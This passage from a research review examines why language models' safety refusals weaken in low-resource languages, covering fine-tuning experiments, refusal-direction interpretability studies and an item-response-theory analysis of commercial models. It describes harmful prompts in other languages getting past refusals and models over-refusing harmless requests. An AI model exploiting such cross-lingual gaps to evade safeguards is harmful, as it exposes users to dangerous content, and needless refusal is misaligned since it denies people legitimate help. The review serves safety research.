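Shen and colleagues also tested their explanation by adding pretraining. They repeated the ten-language fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further training on multilingual text. The harmful rate fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 55.0% in high-resource languages. They take this as evidence that more multilingual text helps. But both rates fell by 2.4 points, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 13.2 points. The test therefore doesn't support the idea that this kind of pretraining closes the gap, although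 the pretraining may have included too little text in the five low-resource languages for the test to be informative.

Even if the argument is right, a lack of text in a language would widen the gap by making safety training less effective. The two causes would therefore interact, and neither would account for a fixed share of the gap.

### Changing the languages in the safety data

More recent experiments use stronger models and vary the languages of the safety examples. The most systematic, in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, covers 12 European languages. The researchers started with altered copies of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that answered most harmful requests, then used DPO to train them to prefer refusals, with 2,889 examples per language. A language model wrote the prompts directly in each language, which avoids some translation errors.

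The study counts Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. The table shows average unsafe rates on 1,400 test prompts per language.

| Languages in the safety data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (altered copy) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
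| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

For the 70B model, safety training with English examples alone removed most of the unsafe answers in every language but left a gap of 7.9 points. With examples in all twelve languages, the gap was 0.6 points. The share of unsafe answers fell most in Slovenian, from 19.8% with English examples to 1.5% with examples in all twelve languages.

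These two versions had almost the same general capability, scoring 68.5% and 68.2% on Global-MMLU in the three low-resource languages tested. The choice of safety data therefore changed the gap by about 7 points with the same pretraining text and almost the same measured capability. This is some of the clearest evidence that safety training contributes to the gap separately from pretraining data and capability.

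The number of examples may explain part of the difference, because the twelve-language mix was twelve times as large as the English-only set. It probably does not explain all of it, because the mix of six high-resource languages was six times as large and still left an unsafe rate of 5.2% in the low-resource languages.

For the 8B model, the balanced mix had the highest average unsafe rate of the four mixes in the paper's figures (3.5%, compared with 2.5% for English only), although the text says it worked best for both models. However, English-only training often made the 8B model answer in the wrong language. The share of answers in the prompt's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Refusals in English are safe, but a Slovak speaker may not understand them.

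The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, using the same number of examples for each. Latvian examples lowered the unsafe rate in Latvian from 53.9% to 8.1%. This contradicts the idea that safety examples in lower-resource languages barely help, at least for a language with as much text as Latvian. But English examples lowered the Latvian rate slightly further, to 6.2%, while the unsafe rate in English was still 35.0% after training on Latvian examples. Latvian examples therefore improved safety less than English ones, as Shen and colleagues would predict.

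These experiments probably make safety training look easier than it is. The altered copies had already been through Meta's safety training, so a few thousand examples may have restored behaviour the models had partly kept. The test prompts also came from the same process as the training prompts.

### Changing the training method

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, kept the safety data fixed and changed how models learned from it. They translated 100 safety examples into six languages, which with the English originals gave 700 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They then measured how strongly a model favours the safe answer in each pair:

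reward gap = average log-probability per token of the safe answer − the same average for the unsafe answer

In Llama 3.1 8B, the average reward gap was 1.58 in English but only 0.05 in Swahili and 0.04 in Bengali. Ordinary preference training tries to raise it directly in every language, using translated examples that may be poor. MPO instead uses the original model's English reward gap on the same example as a target:

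loss = (β × reward gap in L − reward gap in English)² + penalty for changing how the model represents English prompts

The constant β sets the scale. The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | English | Bengali | Swahili | Gap between Swahili and English (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 14.6% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 23.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.7% | 31.7% | 39.4% | 26.7 |
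| DPO | 6.3% | 22.9% | 37.1% | 30.8 |
| MPO | 2.2% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 8.6 |

The failure of one training method is weak evidence that pretraining is the bottleneck. MPO cut the Swahili rate by more than two thirds, using the same model, Llama 3.1, and the same 700 pairs as the two standard methods. A researcher who had tried only those two methods might have concluded that the model knew too little Swahili for safety training to work.

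Zhao and colleagues also varied the translation quality and gave the methods up to 400 examples per language. MPO remained the best method throughout. Extra examples helped less and less, and made some of the other methods worse. Average scores on ordinary tasks in the six languages changed little or improved, but these tasks do not measure whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests.

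Their attack success rates include irrelevant answers as successful attacks, so they are not comparable with the original MultiJail figures. Some of the improvement in Swahili may therefore come from the model giving clear refusals instead of incoherent answers.

The method also seems less reliable when other researchers use it. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) applied MPO to the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B and tested the model on 313 harmful prompts per language. Unsafe answers fell from 6 to 0 in English and from 179 to 152 in Bengali, but rose from 109 to 135 in Hebrew. The paper calls this a zero-shot test, which may mean the training data did not include these languages.

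*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that extra safety training lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate on MultiJail prompts in Bengali but not in Swahili. The Swahili rate was 94.9% before the extra training, 96.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 94.9% after DPO. The Bengali rate fell from 22.2% to 8.9% after supervised fine-tuning and to 15.6% after DPO. It is unclear whether the training data included Swahili, and a rate this high could reflect incoherent answers as well as harmful ones.

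Safety problems can also arise in languages with plenty of text. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models on safety examples in English alone or in both English and Italian. English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse. Training in both languages repeatedly did worse than other methods, while safety instructions in the prompt generally helped. A shortage of pretraining text is unlikely to explain the Italian results, so the details of the safety training probably matter.

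### What safety training gains and costs in each language

Yoon and colleagues compared each of four released models with an altered copy that refuses much less often. The copies stood in for the models before safety training, since developers rarely publish those versions. The team measured unsafe rates on MultiJail in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. In the table, the columns for other languages show averages over the five languages besides English.

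| Model | English, altered copy | Other languages, altered copy | English, released model | Other languages, released model | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.5% | 33.3% | 7.9% | 13.1% | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.0% | 64.4% | 6.7% | 5.2% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.8% | 83.9% | 5.4% | 6.7% | +1.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 78.7% | 76.6% | 6.7% | 7.0% | +2.5 |

Yoon and colleagues emphasise that most non-English languages gained less safety than English, but the differences are small. With 315 prompts per language, an English rate of 7% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The largest was for Qwen3 in Korean, where the unsafe rate fell by 65.1 points, compared with 72.1 in English. For Llama 3.3, only Thai gained more than English, and it is also the only one of the five that Meta officially supports for that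 model.

These results suggest that recent safety training covers widely used languages fairly evenly, but they do not show whether this is true of languages such as Igbo. The altered copies are also imperfect substitutes for models that never had safety training. The Llama copy gave unsafe answers to only about a third of the prompts, so it may have kept much of its safety training.

Safety training can also make a model less helpful. To measure this, Yoon and colleagues used harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. GPT-5-mini judged which model in each pair gave the more helpful answer. The "safety cost" is the win rate of the altered copy, so 50% means the two models are equally helpful.

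| Model | Safety cost in English | Average in the other languages | Difference (points) | Difference for answers of similar length (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | −5.9 |

The paper concludes that non-English users consistently bear a higher "cost", but this is clear for only two of the four models, and the opposite is true for Qwen3. The word "cost" is also misleading for Gemma and Qwen2.5. Their scores are below 50%, which means the judge usually preferred the released model in every language, but more often in English than in the others.

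The differences for Gemma and Qwen2.5 seem related to safety. On ordinary prompts that would not trigger a refusal, the difference shrank from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to −0.1 for Qwen2.5. Refusals explained most of the difference on the hardest set of prompts. On the other two sets, the models often answered but gave less detailed or less practical information.

Some refusals of supposedly harmless prompts may also be reasonable. When Neuwinger and colleagues asked native or fluent speakers to check a sample of the study's harmless prompts, the speakers agreed with only 65% of the labels.

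Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's smaller loss of helpfulness outside English to safety training that does not take effect there. Their comparison of two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, retrained with and without English safety data, fits this explanation. The copy without safety data won 57.9% of comparisons in English but only 41.6% on average in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. English safety data therefore made the model less helpful on borderline prompts in English but not in the other languages.

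The check supports using altered copies, because both methods gave the same pattern for Qwen3. It does not confirm the larger non-English disadvantage for Gemma and Qwen2.5, since the researchers did not retrain either model. The explanation for Qwen3 is also incomplete. The released Qwen3 32B gained nearly as much safety in other languages as in English, so its safety training did work in those languages.

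### When harmless training changes safety

A change in a model's safety after safety training may not come from the safety examples, because training on harmless examples can change safety too. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured this effect in six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 1,000 harmless requests and answers with the help of Gemini and translated them into eight languages. They fine-tuned each model on one language at a time, repeating every run three times.

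They then tested the models on 440 harmful prompts, in English and in the language used for fine-tuning. The table shows how often three of the models complied before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Fine-tuning language | English prompts, before | English prompts, after | Prompts in that language, before | Prompts in that language, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
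| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

Training on the same harmless content could make a model more or less compliant with harmful requests, depending on the language of the content. Llama 3.2 became more compliant in Portuguese after training on Portuguese, but less compliant in Hindi after training on Hindi. Qwen3 also became less compliant, but this may be a sign of damage, since it became less willing to answer harmless requests too.

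Changes in capability did not explain the pattern. On a short general-knowledge test, Gemma 3 1B tended to be more compliant when its score improved, while Llama 3.2 1B became more compliant as its score fell. Llama 3.2 3B showed the same tendency as Gemma 3 1B, but more weakly. The other three models generally became less compliant while their scores rose or stayed about the same. This comparison used compliance with English prompts, so it is weaker evidence about capability and safety within other languages.

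In the smallest Llama and Gemma models, compliance rose more in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. The increase correlated with Joshi class (0.84 for Llama and 0.70 for Gemma), but the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant in the larger models. The comparison covered only nine languages, and poor translation may have affected the result for Irish, since native speakers judged 17% of the sampled Irish training examples inaccurate.

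Yoon and colleagues controlled for this in their retraining check by replacing one copy's safety data with the same number of harmless examples. The Llama 2 comparison has no such control.

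## Whether models recognise harmful requests they fail to refuse

Suppose a model answers a harmful request in Hausa that it would refuse in English. It may not have understood that the request was harmful, which is a capability failure and calls for better Hausa skills. Or it may have understood and answered anyway, which means the safety training that works in English did not carry over to Hausa and needs improving. Users see the same answer in both cases.

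A model can summarise a request correctly without recognising that it is harmful, so researchers have started to look for signs of recognition in models' internal activity.

### How researchers look inside a model

Researchers take one layer's internal representations of many harmful prompts, which are long lists of numbers, and average them. They do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

harm direction = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

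Many papers call this the refusal direction, because changing a model's activity along it can change how often the model refuses. To compare the directions from two languages, researchers use cosine similarity:

cosine similarity of x and y = (x · y) / (length of x × length of y)

Here x · y means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if unrelated and −1 if opposite. It doesn't depend on length, so a faint signal can have a cosine of 1 with a strong one.

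These methods need access to a model's internals, so the studies that use them cover open models, mostly with 7 to 30 billion parameters, and not the leading commercial ones.

### Four African languages

In August 2026, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the English harm direction in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They machine-translated prompts from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that models should decline. Native speakers corrected these literal translations and also wrote a localised version of each, with wording that local people would be more likely to use. The researchers then measured how much of the English signal each language kept:

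retained share = (English direction · direction in L) / (English direction · English direction)

A share of 100% would mean harmful prompts in L move the model's activity as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. A negative share means they move it the opposite way. The table shows results for literal translations.

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
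| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the twelve shares are below 10%, and six are negative. The results for localised prompts were similar. Swahili in Llama is the exception. Native speakers who read the models' answers also judged that Llama refused better in Swahili than in the other three languages.

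Within each language, the harm directions from literal and localised prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models represent the harmful concepts but do not connect them to safety mechanisms. If so, most of the failures would be due to inadequate safety training.

### Whether the high similarity shows understanding

The similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 is weak evidence of understanding, because the two versions of the prompt being compared are in the same language and can share most of their words. In one Swahili pair, a request for help opening a fake bank account, the versions differ only in the word for "fake". A model that knew no Swahili would still represent them similarly.

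The calculation also raises the similarity. Both directions come from subtracting the same average for harmless prompts, and those prompts come from other datasets. Suppose a representation had only two numbers, one for the style of the text and one for its meaning. If the average is (0, 0) for harmless prompts, (10, 1) for literal harmful ones and (10, −1) for localised harmful ones, the cosine similarity between the two directions is 99/101, or about 0.98, even though their meaning values have opposite signs.

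The native speakers' notes suggest that the models often did not understand the prompts. Qwen replied to some Twi prompts in French, guessing they were in Wolof. Mistral responded to an Amharic prompt with strings that are not Amharic words. The paper says that Mistral "clearly understands" a Swahili request to find a buyer for stolen goods, but the note on that example says it failed to understand the literal version and only partly understood the localised one.

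A better test would compare the model's representation of each prompt with its representations of the English translation and of unrelated English prompts. If the model understood the prompt, its representation should be clearly closer to that of the translation.

### A shared signal with weaker separation

The low retained shares seem to contradict an earlier, widely cited result. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. They call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 3.5% in German, but 82.9% in Yoruba.

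The harm directions were roughly parallel across languages. Interfering with the direction from English, German, Chinese or Thai also changed refusals in all the other languages, so these models seem to use much the same internal signal for refusal in each language. The researchers warn that this may not hold for languages with extremely little data. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language they tested.

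If the signal is shared, something else must explain why models refuse less in some languages. Wang and colleagues point to how clearly a model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, which they measured with the silhouette score. For each prompt, this is:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Here a is the average distance to other prompts of the same kind, and b is the average distance to prompts of the other kind. An average score near 1 means the two groups form distinct clusters, and one near 0 means they overlap. Llama scored 0.50 in English but only 0.22 to 0.32 in German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba.

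Poor separation cannot fully explain Llama's results, though. Of the four non-English languages, Yoruba had the highest separation score and German the lowest, yet Llama was far less safe in Yoruba than in German.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (2026), presented at ICML, found that in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts were less separated in low-resource languages than in English. The size of this difference was strongly correlated with attack success rates. The paper concludes that poor separation causes the safety failures, but a correlation cannot establish this, since a shortage of text could cause both poor separation and weak refusals.

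In October 2026, Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the 2025 study to three more languages, using Qwen2.5 14B:

| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Only the Belarusian harm direction was parallel to the English one at the layer where the English signal was most useful. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, which has far more text, so the model may understand it better than the amount of Belarusian text would suggest. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at later layers, and the Tajik direction at earlier layers. The African study's retained shares all come from layer 16, so they could miss a signal that is stronger at other layers.

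Strengthening the English signal in the model reduced the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in these languages, but the result does not show that it had recognised the harm, because a strong enough push towards refusal might also make it refuse harmless requests.

### A signal that is present but too weak

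Aziz and colleagues tested recognition more directly. They extended the same translated prompts to 23 languages and gave them to Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

They then took a harm direction from the high-resource languages and scored every prompt by how far the model's activity lay along it. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. However, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

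An invented example shows how this can lead to fewer refusals. Suppose a model refuses any prompt with a score of at least 6:

| | English | Language L |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of three harmless prompts | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Scores of three harmful prompts | 7, 8, 9 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Harmful prompt scores above harmless one | 100% of pairs | 100% of pairs |
| Silhouette score | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Difference between the averages | 6 | 3 |
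| Harmful prompts refused | 100% | 0% |

In language L, every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, but the two groups are less separated than in English and the signal is half as strong. The ICML finding of weaker separation is therefore compatible with Aziz and colleagues' finding that models still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Aziz and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to detect harmful prompts from a model's internal activity. For each low-resource language, they adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. Their results allow a comparison between what the classifier detected and what the model refused:

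| Model | Harmful prompts the model refused | Harmful prompts the classifier flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | 67.9% |

For at least 55.7% of the harmful prompts (84.5 minus 28.8), the classifier detected the harm from Qwen's internal state, but Qwen did not refuse. The minimum is 35% for Llama and 20% for Gemma. The classifier missed about a third of the harmful prompts in Llama, so poor recognition may explain more of Llama's failures to refuse.

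These figures probably overstate how much the models understood. The harmful and harmless prompts come from different English collections, so the classifier may partly detect differences in topic or style. A model could also recognise one alarming word without understanding the request, and a classifier can find information that the model does not use.

However, the signal does affect behaviour. When the researchers strengthened it for flagged prompts and weakened it for the rest, the models refused 67.2% of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages, up from 43.9%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful prompts that the model still did not refuse. But in Qwen, it had flagged 68% of such prompts, so strengthening the signal was not enough to make the model refuse them.

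### Two studies of the same models and languages

Differences in measurement can reconcile most of these studies, but the findings of Oppong et al. and Aziz et al. seem to conflict. Both teams tested Qwen2.5 7B in Swahili and Amharic. Oppong et al. found slightly negative retained shares in both languages, which implies that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. Aziz et al. found that harmful prompts usually scored higher.

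The choice of layer is unlikely to be the reason, since the first study used layer 16 and the second used layer 15. The second study pooled ten high-resource languages instead of using English alone, which could matter a little.

The difference in harmless prompts is a more likely explanation. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless prompts in every language. Oppong and colleagues took theirs from one dataset for English and from others for the African languages, including a collection of translated sentences for Twi. Their harm directions may therefore partly reflect differences between datasets, which could hide a signal shared across languages. Some of their "harmful" prompts are also mild, such as a request for an antidepressant prescription, which would make any signal of harm weaker.

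The retained shares below 10% are therefore weak evidence that these models lack a shared harm signal in African languages. Repeating the study with the same harmless prompts in every language would show how much of the result is due to the datasets.

### From recognition to refusal

A model could recognise harm in the same way in two languages but refuse in only one. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found some evidence of this in Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and major Indian languages. They matched each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one, which avoids most of the problems with comparing different datasets.

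In the middle layers, the harm directions in Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the English one. The change in activity that accompanied a refusal occurred mostly in later layers and was almost unrelated to the harm direction. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its many specialised parts, called experts. The experts most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but hardly at all in the last layer.

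Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the safety gap is not a failure to detect harm. But the harm signal was weaker in the Indian languages, where its length was 22 to 25, than in English, where it was 37.4. When they strengthened it, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones, so weaker detection could still cause part of the gap. The results also provide little evidence about languages that Sarvam was not designed for, such as Twi.

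Other studies also find that languages share the most in the middle layers. *LASA* (2026) reports that harmful prompts in English and Swahili form one cluster there and harmless prompts form another. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, broke down the activity of three models in eight languages, most of them high-resource, into features. The features most closely linked to harmful or safe answers overlapped most between languages in the middle layers, but their link to those answers was strongest in late layers.

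In those late layers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B mixed safety features with features that identify the language, while Gemma 2 9B kept them largely separate. This fits the higher refusal rate that Aziz and colleagues found for Gemma in low-resource languages, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, compared "safety pathways" in English with those in nine other languages. These pathways are linked pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers that help a model refuse. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B were safer in languages that shared more pathways with English. Disabling the shared pathways weakened refusals far more than disabling the same number of random ones, so the shared pathways do contribute to safety.

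Miao and colleagues argue that limited understanding cannot fully explain the failures, because a model may answer an ordinary question correctly in the same language. This is weak evidence, since a general-knowledge question may be much easier to understand than a harmful request. They also used harmful requests paired with refusals to identify the pathways, so few shared pathways could mean that a model is bad at writing refusals in a language, rather than that it recognises harm but fails to act on it.

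Whether a model can write a refusal matters for the other studies too. The judge that Aziz and colleagues used counted garbled or irrelevant answers as failures to refuse. Their classifier, which used Qwen's internal activity, flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts in Amharic, but Qwen refused only 4.4%. Native speakers in the African study found that Qwen's Amharic was often badly corrupted, so it may have been unable to write a coherent refusal rather than failing to act on harm it recognised.

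Nawal and colleagues found a similar problem in languages with much more text. When they required four small models to answer in Chinese or Hindi, an automated check classified only 40.0% of a sample of non-harmful answers as genuine refusals. Another 51.5% were either unusable or cited difficulties with the language.

To attribute a model's failure to refuse a harmful request to safety training, researchers need to show that the model recognised the harm and could have written a refusal. They could test whether it can write a refusal by asking it to politely decline a harmless invitation in the same language as the request.

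## Separating model, language and prompt effects with item response theory

If a model gives more unsafe answers in Swahili than in English, the cause could be that model, something that makes Swahili hard for every model, or a few badly translated prompts. An unsafe rate combines all three. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates them separately by comparing the responses of many models to the same prompts.

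### From school tests to safety tests

Suppose one student scores 60% on a hard maths test and another scores 70% on an easy one. The percentages don't show who is better at maths. Item response theory puts the ability of students and the difficulty of questions on a single scale. In its simplest version, only the difference between the two matters:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

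A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if the student's ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower.

Some questions separate strong students from weak ones better than others do. A second version of the model therefore multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by the question's discrimination. With a discrimination of 2, the same two students would have chances of 88% and 12%. A third version adds a minimum chance of success, since students can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions.

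A question can also be harder for one group than for another of equal ability. A maths problem about cricket scores, for example, may confuse students who have never seen the game. Testing researchers call this differential item functioning.

In a safety test, the models take the place of students, the harmful prompts are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct.

### The formula for several languages

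*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, by Max Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University, extends the second version to several languages:

log-odds of a safe answer = α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

| Term | Meaning | Differs between |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's overall safety | Models |
| δ | Adjustment to the model's safety in this language | Models and languages |
| β | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English | Prompts |
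| γ | General difficulty of the language | Languages |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | Prompts and languages |
| α | Discrimination of the prompt | Prompts |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero in English.

Suppose a model has an overall safety of 2.0 and a prompt has a hardness of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1.5. In English, the log-odds of a safe answer are 1.5 × (2.0 − 0.5) = 2.25, which is a probability of 90%. In Swahili, suppose the model's adjustment is −0.3, the language difficulty is 0.2 and the prompt-specific gap is 0.6. The log-odds are then:

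1.5 × [(2.0 − 0.3) − (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.6)] = 0.6

The probability of a safe answer in Swahili is therefore 65%. The log-odds fell by 1.65, of which the prompt-specific gap accounts for 0.90, the model's adjustment for 0.45 and the language difficulty for 0.30. If a better translation removed the prompt-specific gap, the probability would rise to 82%.

### Why the terms need anchors

The answers alone can't determine all of these terms. Suppose Swahili has a language difficulty of 0.2 and three prompts have gaps of 0.6, 0 and 0.3. A language difficulty of 0.5 with gaps of 0.3, −0.3 and 0 would predict the same answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, describe the equivalent problem for tests of people. If every question might be harder for one group, researchers can't tell whether that group scored lower because the questions were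 harder for it or because its ability was lower.

The usual solution is to find anchors, which are questions known to be equally hard for people of equal ability in both groups. If the second prompt in the example is an anchor, its gap is zero, so only the first set of values is possible.

Zhang and colleagues didn't know in advance which prompts were anchors, so they chose some from the data. They started with prompts that received safe answers between 5% and 95% of the time, and kept the 40 that behaved most similarly in English and the other languages. They then set priors (assumptions about which values are plausible before seeing the data) on the gaps. The prior for the 40 anchors keeps the gap very close to zero. The prior for the other 275 prompts pulls most gaps towards zero but allows a few to be large.

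They tested this way of choosing anchors on simulated answers, where they knew which prompts had a gap. The table shows the share of the 40 chosen anchors that were wrong.

| Direction of the simulated gaps | A quarter of prompts have gaps | Half of prompts have gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Half harder and half easier than in English | 1% | 4% |
| All harder than in English | 8% | 60% |
| Mixed as in the real estimates | 9% | 27% |
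| Any direction, with anchors chosen at random | 25% | 50% |

The method works well when the gaps go in both directions. When half the prompts are harder and none are easier, it does worse than choosing at random. The third row is more reassuring, but it uses the pattern of gaps that the researchers estimated with their own anchors, so it isn't an independent check.

Gaps are quite likely to run in one direction if safety training covers a language poorly. Suppose 200 of the 315 prompts become one unit harder in Swahili because English safety training does not carry over to them, while the other 115 stay the same. A method that prefers few gaps could give Swahili a language difficulty of 1 and the 115 unchanged prompts gaps of −1, rather than giving the 200 harder prompts gaps of 1. Lyu, Wang and Xu (2025) warn in *Multi-Group Regularized Gaussian Variational Estimation* that a similar method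 works poorly if more than half of the questions shift in the same direction.

Anchors leave a second ambiguity. Adding 0.3 to both Swahili's language difficulty and every model's Swahili adjustment changes none of the predictions. "Swahili is a hard language" and "models are less safe in Swahili" are therefore equivalent in the formula, and only the priors divide the effect between the two terms. The average adjustment outside English was −0.26, so some of the effect shared across models ended up in the adjustments instead of the language difficulty. It is safer to interpret the two terms together, as how safe a model is in a language on typical prompts.

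### Sixteen models and 1.9 million answers

Zhang and colleagues gave the 315 MultiJail prompts, in all ten languages, to 16 commercial models: six Gemini, four Grok, three GPT, two Claude and one DeepSeek. Most were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers ran each model with up to four settings for the randomness of its answers, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, for a total of about 1.9 million answers.

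GPT-5.2 judged the answers, counting one as safe if the model clearly refused or gave only general information that nobody could act on. On a sample of 300 answers, two human evaluators agreed with its verdicts 93% and 97% of the time. Invalid and missing answers together made up 0.7% of the total. The analysis excluded invalid answers, so they do not make a model look safer, whereas they can in the original MultiJail figures.

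The 61 configurations provide much less information than 61 different models would, because configurations of the same model had almost identical safety estimates. This matters especially for the prompt-specific gaps. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran 18,000 simulated conditions and found that the faster estimation methods can give unreliable results for individual questions when there are few models or their abilities are clustered. Zhang and colleagues used one of these methods. They estimated similar gaps from different sets of answers (a correlation of about 0.89), but every set came from the same models.

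### Models that are least safe in English

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

The difference was large for Grok. With reasoning turned off, Grok models gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali. With it on, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%. DeepSeek's result is weaker evidence, since all four configurations are of one model, which gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time overall.

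Grok might have seemed safer in other languages only because it did not understand the prompts. To check this, the researchers used GPT-4.1 Mini to search Grok's responses for signs of this problem, such as a request for a translation or an answer unrelated to the prompt.

| Language | Answers showing incomprehension | Unsafe rate | Unsafe rate without those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
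| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

The paper gives an overall incomprehension rate of 2.2%, which matches the average for the three languages other than English. This level explains very little of the reversal, since about 31% of the Javanese answers would have to show incomprehension for the Javanese rate to match the English one. The check is fairly lenient, though. It counted every refusal of a harmful request as a sign of understanding, so a model that recognised one alarming word and refused would pass.

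A lack of text or capability does not easily explain the reversal, since models are trained on more text in English than in any other language and are usually most capable in it. The researchers do not know the cause. They suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently, which would make the reversal a result of later training. When they read 300 pairs of answers from the affected configurations, they found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages.

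In a repeat of the analysis on part of XSafety with 53 configurations, English was again the least safe language for 22. Eight Grok configurations from the original 22 no longer showed this reversal, while eight GPT configurations now did. The reversal is therefore not limited to MultiJail, but whether a particular model shows it depends on the test.

### Prompts that are harder in one language

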